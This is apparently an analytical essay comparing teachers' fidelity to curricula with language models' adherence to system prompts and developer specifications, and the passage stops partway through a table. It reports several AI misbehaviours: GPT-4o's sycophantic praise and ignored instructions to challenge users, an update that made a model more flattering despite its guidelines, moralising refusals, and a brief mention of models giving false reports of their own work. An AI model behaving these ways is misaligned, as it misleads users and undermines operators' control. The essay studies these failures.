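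Many American teachers may have been teaching just as they meant to, whether from conviction or habit, so the figures don't show that they were failing to do what they intended. In 1998, Stigler and Hiebert reported in the magazine of the American Federation of Teachers on an earlier video study in which teachers named the main thing they wanted students to learn from the lesson. Of the American teachers, 61 percent named a skill, such as performing a procedure. Of the Japanese teachers, 73 percent wanted students to think about something in a new way.

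The later analysis also gives a reason not to judge teaching by its format. Teachers in high-performing countries often made mathematical connections through methods that American educators regard as traditional, with the teacher doing much of the work. Mrs Oublier, by contrast, used small groups but did not have them discuss the mathematics.

A recent reform in Benin separates procedure from manner more directly. The education ministry introduced new materials for the first two grades and a lesson sequence called "I do, we do, you do", in which the teacher demonstrates a skill, practises it with the class, and then has pupils try it alone. For IDinsight's *Fidelity to design vs. fidelity to best practice*, evaluators observed more than 100 reading and mathematics lessons and interviewed teachers and school directors in 55 schools, as part of a nationally representative study.

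Most of the lessons followed the sequence, and almost all the teachers used the new materials. Teachers were much less consistent in adjusting lessons to what pupils said and did. They walked around and checked answers but rarely changed the lesson as a result. Stages meant for practice often consisted of repetition and copying. IDinsight gives no percentages for these findings, so the size of the difference is unclear.

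Benin is imperfect evidence about how people follow instructions, because the new materials helped teachers structure lessons but offered little guidance on responding to pupils. If nobody had clearly told the teachers to adjust their lessons, their failure to do so had more to do with quality of delivery than with adherence. The operator of the career-reflection agent, by contrast, had given written instructions about the manner it wanted.

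### GPT-4o under two system prompts

In the 2025 career-reflection trial, Serena Soh and colleagues randomly assigned young adults to complete a four-day programme either by talking with GPT-4o or by answering nearly identical questions in an online form. Participants chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a way around it, planned three concrete steps, and imagined their future selves.

The team ran the trial twice, first with students and then with a national American sample. The students had found the agent repetitive, so the team rewrote the system prompt between the studies. The first prompt cast GPT-4o as a "career reflection facilitator" under fairly tight control, and the second cast it as a "conversation partner" with more freedom. The audit can therefore compare the same model on the same activities under different instructions. But the participants also changed, so either change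 could explain a difference between the studies.

Nepal and colleagues analysed all 17,930 turns from 687 sessions with 185 people. About half the turns were GPT-4o's, and they coded each of these for nine kinds of move, including praise, advice, challenge and asking for a decision. A turn could contain several kinds. Two people first independently coded the same 100 of GPT-4o's turns and 100 of the participants' turns. The researchers then tested four language models on the turns where the two people had agreed, and chose two to code the full set.

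| Behaviour | First prompt | First study | Second prompt | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies of at most two sentences | Be concise | 24% of turns | One or two sentences | 72% of turns |
| Scripted ending | Required | 97% of sessions | Required | 98% of sessions |
| Advice | Offer suggestions | 20% of turns | Not mentioned | 8% of turns |
| Several questions at once | Ask only one at a time | 39% of turns | Not mentioned | 42% of turns |
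| At least 15 responses from the user | Required | 7% of sessions | No minimum | Not applicable |
| Praise or reassurance | Do not overdo it | 84% of turns | Do not validate automatically | 51.7% of turns |
| Challenge | Not mentioned | 1.1% of turns | Ask gently challenging questions | 1.2% of turns |
| Restating what the user said | Distil and connect insights | 89% of turns | Summarise occasionally | 84% of turns |

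GPT-4o also used the prescribed wording the few times the conversations called for a scripted response to a crisis or a request to stop early.

The praise figure includes brief openers such as "Great", which made up about 40 percent of the praise in the sample that people coded, so GPT-4o offered praise with real content in roughly a third of its turns. Although half of the turns contained no praise, which could be read literally as obeying the second prompt's ban on validating "everything the user says", the praise depended little on what the participant had just said. GPT-4o gave it between 48 and 57 percent of the time whether someone was exploring options, describing a problem, revising a plan or typing a few words. The rate rose to 67 percent after someone committed to something.

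Challenge was far rarer, and 55 percent of participants in the second study encountered none in any of their sessions. The researchers consider this their cleanest result because they can compare a prompt that asked for challenge with one that never mentioned it, and the rate of challenge was almost the same.

Challenge was also the behaviour that the two human coders found hardest to identify. Their kappa for it, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was only 0.34, compared with 0.65 or more for most of the other codes. Kappa tends to be low for rare events, though, and the published scores imply that the coders agreed on 93 of the 100 turns and that at least one of them saw a challenge in roughly nine. They also used a strict definition, under which GPT-4o had to raise a doubt of its own, so a probing question about a worry the participant had already mentioned did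 not count. The person who wrote "gently challenging" might have been happy with some of those questions. Even if a looser definition multiplied the 1.2 percent several times over, challenge would still occur in only a small minority of turns.

### Exceptions to the pattern

Nepal and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o followed only rules it could be graded on, and none about how to behave. They acknowledge that it also broke some gradable rules, but the paper gives those failures too little weight.

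The rule about asking one question at a time is the clearest example. A program could check it fairly well, yet GPT-4o broke it in 39 percent of turns under the prompt that contained it and in 42 percent under the prompt that did not. The same comparison for challenge gave nearly the same result, so if that one shows that an instruction about manner had no effect, this one shows the same for a countable rule.

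The rule requiring at least fifteen responses failed even more completely. Participants averaged 9.2 turns per session in the first study and 14.2 in the second, which had no minimum. GPT-4o could not satisfy this rule alone, because participants had to keep talking, and it also had to count responses across the whole conversation. A two-sentence limit applies only to the reply the model is writing. Perhaps a rule is easier to follow when the model can satisfy it within one reply, but the one-question rule meets that condition and still failed.

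More than a quarter of replies exceeded even the length cap, though 92 percent stayed within three sentences. An operator who needed short replies for a small screen might not consider that compliant.

Praise is an exception in the other direction. It fell by 32 percentage points under the firmer wording, more than advice did. The new wording may have worked, the new participants may have drawn less praise, or there may have been less room for praise because replies shrank from an average of 3.8 sentences to 2.3. Dividing the share of turns with praise by the average number of sentences per turn gives about 0.22 in both studies, so the shorter replies alone could account for the whole drop. This calculation is crude because the coders recorded only whether a turn contained praise, not how much. Restating hardly declined, so shorter replies did not reduce everything equally.

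Finally, the audit measured only some of the instructions about manner. The second prompt also called for a friendly tone, from neutral to warm, but the coding scheme had no category for warmth. GPT-4o reassured people in half its turns, so it probably sounded friendly. If so, it did follow an instruction about manner, though one that suited its usual style. The instructions it clearly neglected were to praise less, summarise less and disagree more. These may all have gone against its usual style, as well as being hard to count.

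The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the paper's. Several countable rules worked reasonably well, and the operator could have noticed when one did not, since a five-sentence reply visibly breaks a two-sentence limit. The measured instructions about manner worked partly at best, and nothing in an ordinary transcript would have drawn attention to the failure, because a pleasant reply that contains no challenge looks normal, much as Mrs Oublier's lessons did.

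### Decline within a session and the demand to decide

GPT-4o also kept to the length cap less often as conversations went on. In the second study, 82 percent of its replies early in a session met the cap, but only 62 percent did after the fifteenth turn. Adherence was lowest in the third activity, in which participants had to produce three steps with four details each. There, GPT-4o often asked several questions and requested a commitment in the same message. Conversation length and task difficulty may both have contributed, and the two percentages don't separate their effects.

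In the trial's second study, participants who had talked with GPT-4o ended up less committed to their career plans, and more doubtful, than those who had filled in the form. The differences were small, with standardised coefficients between 0.04 and 0.08. Nepal and colleagues looked for behaviour in the conversations that might explain them.

The amount of praise predicted none of the outcomes once the researchers allowed for how doubtful participants had been at the start, even though some participants received praise in 24 percent of GPT-4o's turns and others in 73 percent. The day-by-day analysis also found no relationships in 48 tests of eight conversation features against six measures from that evening's survey. Everyone received at least some praise, so the study can't show what would have happened without any.

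One link remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Participants whom GPT-4o asked more often to settle on a goal, strategy or step were more doubtful at the end. Among the 107 participants, each additional standard deviation in these requests was associated with doubt scores 0.25 standard deviations higher (95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.36).

The transcripts suggest how this might have happened. In one exchange, which the researchers paraphrase, GPT-4o asked a participant to choose between contacting people for advice and applying widely for jobs. The participant wanted to do both. GPT-4o agreed that this made sense, then asked which one the participant would realistically try first. The participant answered, "I guess reaching out first, maybe next week." About 15 percent of the answers to such demands did not include a decision, and GPT-4o nearly always asked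 again. Just over half of these exchanges then ended in a commitment, but participants worded those commitments less firmly. They averaged 3.82 on a five-point scale of certainty, compared with about 4.3 for other commitments. The online form had asked for the same decisions but accepted whatever people wrote.

The explanation is plausible, but indecisive people would also have attracted more demands, and they may have become more doubtful anyway. The researchers controlled for initial doubt, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The link weakened to 0.13 when they left out the activity with the most demands. In the smaller first study, it was 0.10 and not statistically significant.

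Another result fits neither explanation well. The number of repeated demands should predict doubt especially well if asking again caused the doubt, or if repeated demands were a sign of indecision. But its coefficient was only 0.12, which was not significant. Repeated demands were much less common than demands in general, so the estimate may be noisy.

GPT-4o asked for decisions because the script for each activity required one. Following that instruction may have harmed people, while failing to follow the instruction against flattery had no detectable effect. This is a reason to measure benefit separately from fidelity.

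### Whether teachers and models share a cause

Cohen attributes the gap between the framework and Mrs Oublier's teaching largely to what she knew. She had taken one or two mathematics courses at college and had learned to do well in the subject by not asking why things worked. She saw mathematics as a fixed body of truths, so she had little reason to miss the arguments and explanations that the framework called for. *Math Their Way* encouraged this by claiming that the right materials would produce understanding almost by themselves. Her school had barely announced the framework, and she wasn't sure she had ever read it. Her principal also favoured tightly structured lessons under close teacher control, and saw no conflict between these and the framework.

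Some of this cannot apply to GPT-4o, because it received the instruction to challenge people in every conversation of the second study. It could still have lacked a usable idea of what "gently challenging" meant.

In the audit, the researchers gave four 2026 models the full codebook, with worked examples, and tested whether they could recognise a challenge. Claude Sonnet 5 matched the human verdicts well, with a kappa of 0.85. The other three, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored between 0.20 and 0.39, although they did well on most other codes. They had difficulty judging whether an idea had come from the agent or the participant. The scores suggest that the concept is harder for models than the prompt's wording makes it look, but they rest on a handful of clear challenges, and recognising a challenge by a strict definition is a different task from producing one. Asking GPT-4o to write a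 single challenging question for an existing transcript would be a more direct test. If it could do that easily, ignorance would be a poor explanation for its failure to challenge participants in conversation.

Nepal and colleagues propose a different cause. Developers train and benchmark models on what they can score, and countable rules are the easiest to score. The best-known such benchmark, by Zhou, Lu and colleagues, deliberately excludes instructions such as writing in a funny tone. The audit did not test this explanation, and the failure of the one-question rule counts against it, since that rule is easy to score. Developers also train models on people's judgements of which reply is better, and those judgements reward manner. Research cited in the paper attributes flattery partly to this kind of training. GPT-4o may therefore have learned a lot about manner, but in a form that differed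 from what this operator wanted.

The schools also fit a broader version of the idea, which is that people improve at what someone checks and corrects, and the visible parts of a plan are easier to check. In Benin, school directors and inspectors lacked practical tools for giving feedback on teaching, and IDinsight warns that without them classroom visits turn into compliance checks. Where directors did give feedback after a lesson, classroom practice tended to be stronger. Mrs Oublier's superiors celebrated her work, so she heard nothing that might have led her to question it. In each case the teacher could get approval for the format alone. A model that developers reward mainly for following countable rules would be in a similar position. This connection is inferred from separate studies, none of which varied what supervisors or developers checked.

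It is uncertain how far this holds for current models, because the audit covers one older model, one topic and only American participants. Broader benchmarks don't settle the matter, because a single score for system prompts, such as the one in AdvancedIF, combines many kinds of instruction. A more informative test would give a current model prompts that differ in one instruction at a time. Some instructions would be countable and others about manner, and each group would include some that suit the model's usual behaviour and some that go against it. That would show whether GPT-4o ignored the instruction to challenge people because it was vague or because it required something GPT-4o rarely does.

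Nepal and colleagues advise operators to turn instructions about manner into rules that they can check. For example, "Do not be overly agreeable" becomes a limit of one approving phrase per reply, with none in a reply that asks for a decision. They doubt that rewording would be enough to make a model challenge users, so they suggest giving a second model the sole job of raising one counterpoint per session. They say that someone would notice if the new rules failed, but they do not promise that the rules would work better. Mrs Oublier's classroom, where pupils reliably moved their beans, illustrates the risk. A model could just as reliably raise one counterpoint per session without giving anyone a reason to think again.

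## How prior habits fill in and override instructions

GPT-4o may have failed to challenge people in the career-reflection trial because "gently challenging" was too vague, or because its agreeable habits overrode a clear enough instruction. Suppose an operator tells a homework helper to "support students with their maths". The prompt leaves open whether the model may hand over answers, so the model's usual behaviour fills the gap. If the operator writes "never give the final answer" and the model gives it anyway, habit has overridden a clear instruction. Better wording ought to help when the instruction is vague, but it may do little when habit overrides a clear one.

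### How teachers read a new policy as an old one

Education researchers know most about how people fill gaps in instructions. In *Policy implementation and cognition*, Spillane, Reiser and Reimer (2002) argued that teachers and officials who want to carry out a policy still have to work out what it requires, and that they do this with the ideas they already have. Researchers call this account sense-making. It differs from conventional explanations of failed reforms, which blame local people for deciding, consciously or not, against doing what the policy intended.

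Prior habits first affect what teachers notice. Teachers learn about a reform through documents, workshops and remarks from colleagues, and nobody takes in all of it. In later work on how schools respond to government policy, Spillane and Anderson describe people as noticing some cues and ignoring others. A teacher who has never had to justify a mathematical argument may overlook the word "reasoning" and focus on the words "small groups", because she already knows how to use them.

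She then fits what she has noticed to her existing beliefs and experience. People tend to mistake a new idea for one they already hold because they match the two by surface features, which are easier to see than the deeper structure. The 2002 article adds that an experienced teacher has a motive to prefer a reading that requires little change, since it spares her the thought that she has been teaching badly for years. She changes her practice modestly and sincerely believes she has put the reform in place, as Mrs Oublier said she had.

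Spillane, in *Standards Deviation*, tested the account in nine Michigan school districts between 1992 and 1996, as they responded to new state standards in mathematics and science. His team interviewed district officials, gave teachers a questionnaire from TIMSS, and observed 32 of the teachers. Edlefson (2004), in a review with the same title as the book, describes a curriculum director who thought the mathematics standards meant the story problems that schools had always set. A director could also read the standards as a call to make problems more relevant to children's lives, and miss the requirement that pupils understand how scientific inquiry works.

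The standards led districts to rewrite their own policies, and the largest effect was on which topics they covered and in what order. But only three of the nine districts pursued the more ambitious aims of rigorous content and an understanding of inquiry. Officials in those three understood the standards more deeply and had spent much more time discussing them with expert teachers, universities and professional associations. The other districts used their time to meet the state's procedural requirements.

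Three out of nine can't be generalised to Michigan as a whole, because the researchers picked five of the districts for their reputation for innovation. The districts that understood the standards better also mobilised more expertise and put more time into the work, so the study can't cleanly separate understanding from resources. An official who privately dislikes a reform may also find it convenient to describe it as nothing new, and an interviewer could mistake this for an honest misreading. The account is still the more useful one for a comparison with language models, because it explains how an implementer can depart from a text without being lazy or wishing to resist it. Researchers continue to use it. *Organizational Sensemaking during Curriculum Implementation* (Lowell, Fogelman and McNeill, 2024) applied a version to two middle schools that were adopting new science materials.

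The sociologist Dan Lortie traced many of these prior ideas to an "apprenticeship of observation". In *Schoolteacher* (1975), he pointed out that future teachers spend about 13,000 hours as pupils watching other people teach. Pupils see what the teacher does at the front of the room but not the planning behind it or the reasons for choosing one question over another. A new teacher can therefore imitate a lesson well without knowing why its parts are there, and falls back on that imitation when the written curriculum gives no guidance.

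Habits also affect how teachers read the curriculum. Janine Remillard and Martha Bryans (2004) studied eight teachers in one urban school who were using the same new mathematics materials. Some worked through the guides closely, while others took an occasional activity and otherwise taught as before. A teacher's beliefs about what curriculum materials are for influenced how she used them, whether or not she agreed with their view of mathematics. In a review the following year, Remillard distinguished researchers who think of teachers as following or subverting a text from those who think of them as interpreting it. If teachers always interpret, no guide can close the gap between the intended and enacted curriculum, though it may still narrow it. Stein and Kaufman found that teachers taught better from one elementary mathematics programme when they paid attention to its explanations of the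 central mathematical ideas.

### Ms Atwell, Ms Jones and the isopods

*Analysing teachers' curriculum implementation from integrity and actor-oriented perspectives* (Penuel, Phillips and Harris, 2014) shows both gap-filling and override in neighbouring classrooms. Two fifth-grade teachers, called Ms Atwell and Ms Jones in the paper, taught a 12-week unit in which children design a habitat for isopods (pill bugs). The children were meant to pose their own questions, plan their own experiments and revise their ideas based on the results. The two teachers planned their science lessons together, and both admired the unit.

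The researchers analysed the lessons twice. Using what they call the integrity perspective, they took the designers' point of view and assessed whether a teacher's changes fit the purposes of the unit. Using the actor-oriented perspective, they took the teacher's point of view and examined what she thought the unit was for and why she taught it as she did.

Ms Atwell and Ms Jones followed, adapted and skipped the guidance in similar proportions, but their adaptations differed much more. In the lessons they saw, observers recorded Ms Atwell following the guidance 27 times, adapting it eight times and skipping one activity. Ms Jones followed it 19 times, adapted it six times and skipped two activities, and the difference in how much they skipped was not statistically significant. Ms Atwell added questions that made children compare their ideas and explain why isopods need soil or food. Ms Jones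 often listened to ideas without developing them, and at other times told the children what to do. When groups were planning experiments, she told them to keep the two types of soil apart and to smooth the soil flat. Later she gave them a list of questions to research, although the unit's guidance was for the questions to come from the children's own findings.

The interviews help explain what looks erratic from the designers' side. Both teachers described the unit as "student centered", but for Ms Atwell the phrase meant helping children learn to pose questions and plan investigations, while Ms Jones took it to mean letting students do their own thing. A teacher educator had told Ms Jones that it was all right for children to make mistakes, and she understood this as an instruction to keep quiet when they were wrong. The phrase left open what a teacher should do with a wrong idea, and she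 filled the gap with an answer the designers had not intended.

She also found silence very hard. She told the interviewer that she loved to talk, and that knowing things the children didn't made it difficult to "just shut my mouth". So she kept to her own over-strict version of the rule for a while and then broke it. The times she took over look more like habit overriding an instruction, although her remark about the soil was probably good advice, since touching soils would have spoiled the comparison. Penuel and colleagues conclude that the unit should specify when teachers ought to guide children and when to leave them alone.

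The study covers two teachers, and observers missed many of the lessons. Ms Atwell had also helped redesign the unit over a summer, so she knew its authors' intentions better than anyone who only read the finished materials could. As her case shows, two people can agree on every word of an instruction and still teach differently. A tester who counted only completed activities would have rated the two teachers about equally faithful.

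### What models supply when a prompt is silent

Operators leave many requirements out of their prompts. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied what happens to unstated requirements that matter to users, and found that models met them in 41.1 percent of cases. Gap-filling is most helpful in these cases, because the developer has trained the model on what people usually want and the operator doesn't have to write it down.

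But the benefit is fragile. When the researchers changed the model or the prompt, performance was twice as likely to get worse on unstated requirements as on stated ones, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20 percent. An operator may test a homework helper, find that it explains each step, and never think to ask for explanations in the prompt. If the developer then releases a new model with slightly different habits, the explanations may get shorter even though the model still follows every line of the prompt. A school takes the same risk when it hires a new teacher to work from a thin syllabus, but the school can at least see that the teacher has changed.

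Yang and colleagues also found that stating every requirement did not reliably solve the problem, partly because the requirements competed with one another. Choosing which ones to state improved results by an average of 4.8 percent over prompts that stated them all.

Different models fill the same gap in different ways. In *Evaluating and Improving Pedagogical Fit in LLM-Based AI Tutors*, Barlog, Craig and Peng (2026) gave four models identical questions from 30 situations in an introductory programming course, along with what the student already knew and was trying to learn. They then used a program to measure how much of each reply consisted of teaching support, such as worked examples, hints and checks of understanding. On a scale from 0 to 1, ChatGPT scored 0.492, Qwen 3 0.271, Gemma 4 0.185 and Gemini 0.087. Because the prompts were the same, this more than fivefold range comes from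 the models' own tendencies or from how the program counted teaching support. The program searched for keywords and patterns, so a tutor that gave help in unusual wording would have scored too low.

In the same study, Barlog and colleagues rewrote each question to resemble what students often send, with a missing error message, a wrong term or no clear request. The overall score barely changed, from 0.589 to 0.587. The replies offered somewhat less support and matched the student's knowledge less well, but they introduced concepts in a slightly better order. An overall score can therefore stay level while the model responds to the missing information with a more generic lesson.

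### Models and their developers' own guidelines

Operators' prompts are short compared with the guidelines that developers publish for their own models. Anthropic has a "constitution" and OpenAI has a "Model Spec", and both companies use such documents in training. A model that has learned these guidelines should follow them without being reminded.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works. The researchers split three developers' guidelines into 118 statements, such as OpenAI's request that the assistant be "rationally optimistic". GPT-4.1 invented situations to test each statement and wrote prompts for them. In one prompt, a student who has failed an exam wants encouragement, and a model might respond with false guarantees. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in all, and collected replies from 16 models from six companies. A language model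 then judged whether each reply complied with the statement.

For the main score, a model from each developer judges that developer's models against the developer's own text. This is a low bar, since a company could hardly blame failures on an outsider misreading its rules. Anthropic's models complied in 81.6 percent of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9 percent and Google's in 64 percent. Averaging over judges from all three companies gave similar results.

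The researchers deliberately sampled prompts that ranged from easy to troublesome, so these percentages are not failure rates in ordinary use. They used GPT-4.1's replies to find the troublesome prompts, which probably made the test harder for OpenAI's models than for Anthropic's. Google's score is the least informative because its "guidelines" were rules written in 2022 for Sparrow, a research chatbot, and Gemini may never have been trained on them. The models tested, which include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, are well behind those of late 2026.

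OpenAI's guidelines call for refusals of about one sentence, with no preaching. GPT models did well on this. Anthropic's models did better on OpenAI's guidelines overall, but they often refused at length and with commentary that the judges found moralising. Anthropic's models did not see OpenAI's rule during the test, so the result reflects the habits each company's training had produced. An operator gets those habits when the system prompt doesn't mention refusals.

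Another statement tells the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to avoid being prescriptive and to give only generic advice. Nearly every model scored badly on it. In one case the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which might have saved someone's life. Ahmed and colleagues blame the statement's wording. The judges enforced its narrowest clause even though the models had followed its evident purpose. The lowest scores in an audit can therefore result as easily from a badly written instruction as from a model's failure to follow instructions.

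*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) searched systematically for such faults. The researchers generated scenarios in which two legitimate values conflict, such as a company's profits and fairness to its poorer customers, and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' replies diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios. The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. Simultaneous violations by all five were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where the twelve models had diverged as in the rest. Many of these scenarios involved principles that were ambiguous or contradicted each other. Even the models used as judges agreed only moderately on which replies complied.

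This resembles the Michigan districts, where one set of standards produced several local policies. But models from different companies train on different documents, so they could disagree even if every document were clear. Hard dilemmas may also cause both disagreement and violations, and ambiguous wording is only part of what makes them hard. The result for OpenAI's models alone is better evidence because those models share a specification, but it is also a correlation. A direct test would be to rewrite the ambiguous principles, retrain the models and see whether violations fell.

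Habits can also override clear written guidance from a developer. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and made it markedly more sycophantic, although the company's guidelines were against sycophancy. OpenAI traced the problem to how it had weighted various feedback signals in training. Training had rewarded sycophancy despite the guidelines, so the failure can be explained without any ambiguity in them.

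### AI tutors that give the answer away

This conflict is easy to observe in tutoring. A general-purpose model has learned to answer questions, but a tutor's system prompt tells it to withhold the answer. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of work published up to August 2026, attributes the difficulty to training, because a model that has learned to be correct tends to give the whole solution. It cites a study by Shi and colleagues in which tutors tuned to give direct answers scored high on task success and low on teaching quality. On the mathematics tutoring test MathTutorBench, problem-solving and teaching skills also did not improve together.

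Suppose a student asks an AI tutor to solve 3x + 7 = 22. The usual reply works through the steps and ends with x = 5. If the system prompt instructs the model to guide students, it might instead ask what the student could do to both sides to get rid of the 7. If the student replies that they have no idea and just want the answer, what the model has learned about being helpful favours giving it, and only one sentence in the system prompt directs the model to keep guiding.

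Even this apparently clear instruction has gaps. The tutor could write that subtracting 7 leaves 3x = 15 and invite the student to finish, which solves most of the problem without stating the final answer. It could also solve a similar problem with different numbers. Whether either counts as giving the answer away depends on what the operator wanted, and a short ban doesn't specify that. Some failures that look like override will therefore turn out to be gap-filling, particularly when a student has been stuck for a long time and the prompt doesn't cover what to do next.

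In July 2025 OpenAI launched study mode, a ChatGPT setting that guides students with questions and hints. According to the company's announcement, it built the mode from custom system instructions written with teachers, scientists and pedagogy experts. It chose instructions over training because it could revise them quickly as students responded, accepting that this would cause some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes across conversations. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked.

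OpenAI gave no figure for how often study mode behaved inconsistently, and inconsistency alone doesn't prove that the model's old habit of answering was the cause. Gaps in the instructions or ordinary variation between runs could also cause it. OpenAI's plan is more informative than its admission, because a developer with full control over both the prompt and the model treated the prompt as a temporary solution.

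Google had already tried training a model to follow instructions about how to teach. *LearnLM* (2024) describes a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on examples in which a system-level instruction specified the teaching style wanted in that conversation. Google calls this pedagogical instruction following. It aimed to make the model better at adopting whichever approach a teacher or operator describes, rather than build one theory of good teaching into it. Experts compared its conversations with those of other models and preferred LearnLM by an average of 31 percent over GPT-4o, 11 percent over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13 percent over the original Gemini 1.5 Pro. These percentages measure the average strength of preference, not the share of conversations won. The comparison with the original Gemini 1.5 Pro matters most here because the additional training is the main difference between the two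 models. The experts judged how well the models taught people playing learners, so the study doesn't show whether real students learned more.

Later projects reward the tutor directly. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues (2025) trained one through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a score for each attempt, with a second model playing the student. They could adjust how much the score depended on the simulated student solving the problem and how much on good teaching. Adak and colleagues report that rewarding immediate success made the tutor give away more solutions, while rewarding stricter teaching meant that fewer students finished the problem in the short term. Because the tutor's habit of giving answers changed when the experimenters changed the reward, this is useful evidence that the reward helps cause the habit.

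Sonkar and colleagues found that a model trained on dialogues between students and tutors became worse at reasoning and less factually accurate. Adak and colleagues observe that training on example dialogues teaches the form of tutoring but not how to weigh competing educational goals. Lortie made a similar complaint about teachers who had watched thousands of lessons as pupils, though no study has tested whether the two failures have the same source. A tutor model trained with a simulated student may also learn what works on the simulation instead of what helps real students. If the simulated student gives the right answer after any hint, the training can't teach the tutor which hints help.

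Missing information, as well as habit, can limit how well a model follows an instruction. A tutor told to pitch help just beyond what the student can do alone needs some idea of what the student can do. Of the 88 tutoring studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 62 gave the tutor an explicit teaching policy, but only 20 estimated what the learner knew, and 14 of those used the estimate to choose the tutor's next action. In the remaining studies, the tutor had to teach some imagined average student. Supplying the information does not always help. Borchers and Shou found that models adapted their instruction only slightly when researchers varied the student's errors and the skills involved, which suggests that a model can be given the relevant facts and still teach its standard lesson.

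### Changing a belief and changing a trained tendency

A teacher who misreads a reform can explain her reading, and a colleague can dispute it. If someone had asked Ms Jones what she meant by "student centered", they could have told her that guiding children was allowed. A model will also explain itself if asked, but its explanation may not describe what produced its behaviour, as the false reports in Shin's file-checking sessions showed. Conceding a point to one user is also unlikely to change how the model behaves with the next, since the concession lasts only as long as the conversation unless the operator copies it into the system prompt or the developer uses it in training.

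Persuading teachers through argument takes longer than this contrast implies. In Michigan, according to Edlefson, teachers understood more deeply when they had time, regular discussions with other educators, and a sense of obligation to colleagues who were also changing their practice. Ms Atwell read the research behind the unit, taught a first version, and spent a summer revising it, but still said the change pushed her out of her comfort zone. Ms Jones had also piloted the unit and attended the same three hour-long training sessions, and she concluded that she should keep quiet. Teachers' beliefs about teaching seem to change through practice with feedback at least as much as through persuasion, which makes them somewhat more like trained tendencies.

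More specific text changes a model's behavior much faster. Barlog and colleagues took the 62 replies with the weakest scores, most of them from Gemini and Gemma 4, and sent each back, with a diagnosis and a checklist, to the model that wrote it. A typical checklist item required a worked code example with its expected output, a step-by-step breakdown and a question to check understanding. The average score for teaching support rose from 0.073 to 0.345. A course instructor compared the old and new replies and judged 46 of the 62 meaningfully better.

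Some of this gain is less impressive than it looks. The checklist listed the features that the program counted, and replies selected for very low scores would probably have scored higher on a second attempt without any advice. The new replies also did worse on two other measures, more often introducing concepts before their prerequisites and matching the level of thinking the exercise called for less closely. A worked code example counts as support in the scoring, so a tutor could raise its score by giving away the solution. The study shows that models readily add something when told exactly what to add, but not that instructions can stop them from giving the answer.

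That difference suggests how an operator could tell a gap from an override. The operator can make the usual comparison of replies with and without an instruction, then add a third set written under a more explicit version. If "guide the student" changes little but "ask one question and do not state any step of the solution" changes a lot, the first wording left a gap. If the explicit version fails as well, rewriting it again is unlikely to help. GPT-4o's habit of asking several questions at once looks like an override, since the rule against it was already specific and made almost no difference. Researchers who study teachers have to rely on interviews, like those with Ms Jones, to make the same distinction.

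An operator who finds that a model's habit overrides the system prompt has fewer options than a school does. The operator usually cannot retrain the model, and the developer may have reason to keep the habit, because answering directly suits most of its other customers. LearnLM's approach partly avoids this conflict by training the model to adopt whatever style the prompt describes, which leaves the default for other users largely unchanged. Otherwise, the operator can choose a model whose habits are closer to what the operator wants, much as a school might hire a teacher who already teaches that way.

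## What happens when there are many instructions

Gaps and overrides each concern a single instruction, but operators usually write many. Education researchers expect crowded plans to be followed less faithfully. In their framework for implementation fidelity, Carroll and colleagues argued that complex interventions leave more room for variation in delivery, so practitioners are more likely to mishandle or leave out some component. If the same holds for language models, an operator could make a prompt less reliable by adding a sensible rule.

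The classroom evidence is suggestive at best. It comes mostly from comparisons between different programmes, and a programme with more components usually also needs more training, class time and money. Any of these demands could lower fidelity. A proper test would randomly assign teachers to a short or a long version of the same programme, but such trials are rare.

Studies that count components within one programme are more common. Sharon Mihalic and colleagues (2008) followed LifeSkills Training, a three-year drug-prevention course, in 432 American schools. Teachers delivered 86 percent of the prescribed objectives and activities, and 71 percent of them taught every required lesson. Schools often had difficulty finding room in the timetable. These figures are high for a school programme, and they show that teachers can deliver most of a long programme, at least when schools have help with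 training. A study of one programme can't show what would have happened with half as many components, but a tester can run that experiment on a language model in an afternoon.

### The product formula

Suppose a prompt contains n rules and a model follows each with probability p. Suppose also that following one rule has no bearing on following another. The probability of following two particular rules is then p × p, and the probability of following all of them is

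P(all) = pⁿ

With 20 rules, a per-rule rate of 0.97 gives an all-rules rate of 0.54, and a per-rule rate of 0.99 gives 0.82. At 0.97, more than half of replies break at least one rule once the prompt has 23 rules. An operator who wants 90 percent of replies to follow all 20 rules needs a per-rule rate of about 0.995.

Real rules differ in difficulty, so their separate probabilities have to be multiplied. *When Instructions Multiply* reports that GPT-4o's success rates on single rules range from 100 percent for avoiding commas to 62 percent for one kind of character count. If 19 rules never fail and the twentieth succeeds 62 percent of the time, the all-rules rate is 62 percent. Putting the average per-rule rate of 98.1 percent into the formula would overestimate the all-rules rate at 68 percent.

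Dependence between rules can change the result much more. Consider the same case of 20 rules, each followed in 97 percent of replies. If all the failures occur in the same replies, for example because the model sometimes refuses the task altogether, 97 percent of replies follow every rule. If no two failures occur in the same reply, the rate is 1 − 20 × 0.03, or 40 percent. Independence gives 54 percent, much closer to the bottom of that range than to the top.

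The formula also assumes that p stays the same as the list grows, which turns out to be false for several models.

### Tests of the formula

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. Five rules appeared in every list, including a word range, a required closing sentence and an exact number of paragraphs. The others required or banned particular words. Each model wrote 160 essays at each list length.

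The table shows the share of essays that broke no rule. The last two columns give the per-rule rate that would produce these results if failures were independent. These rates were calculated from Eliav's figures by applying the formula in reverse, not measured.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | Implied per-rule rate, 10 rules | Implied per-rule rate, 40 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
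| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 99.4% | 96.5% |
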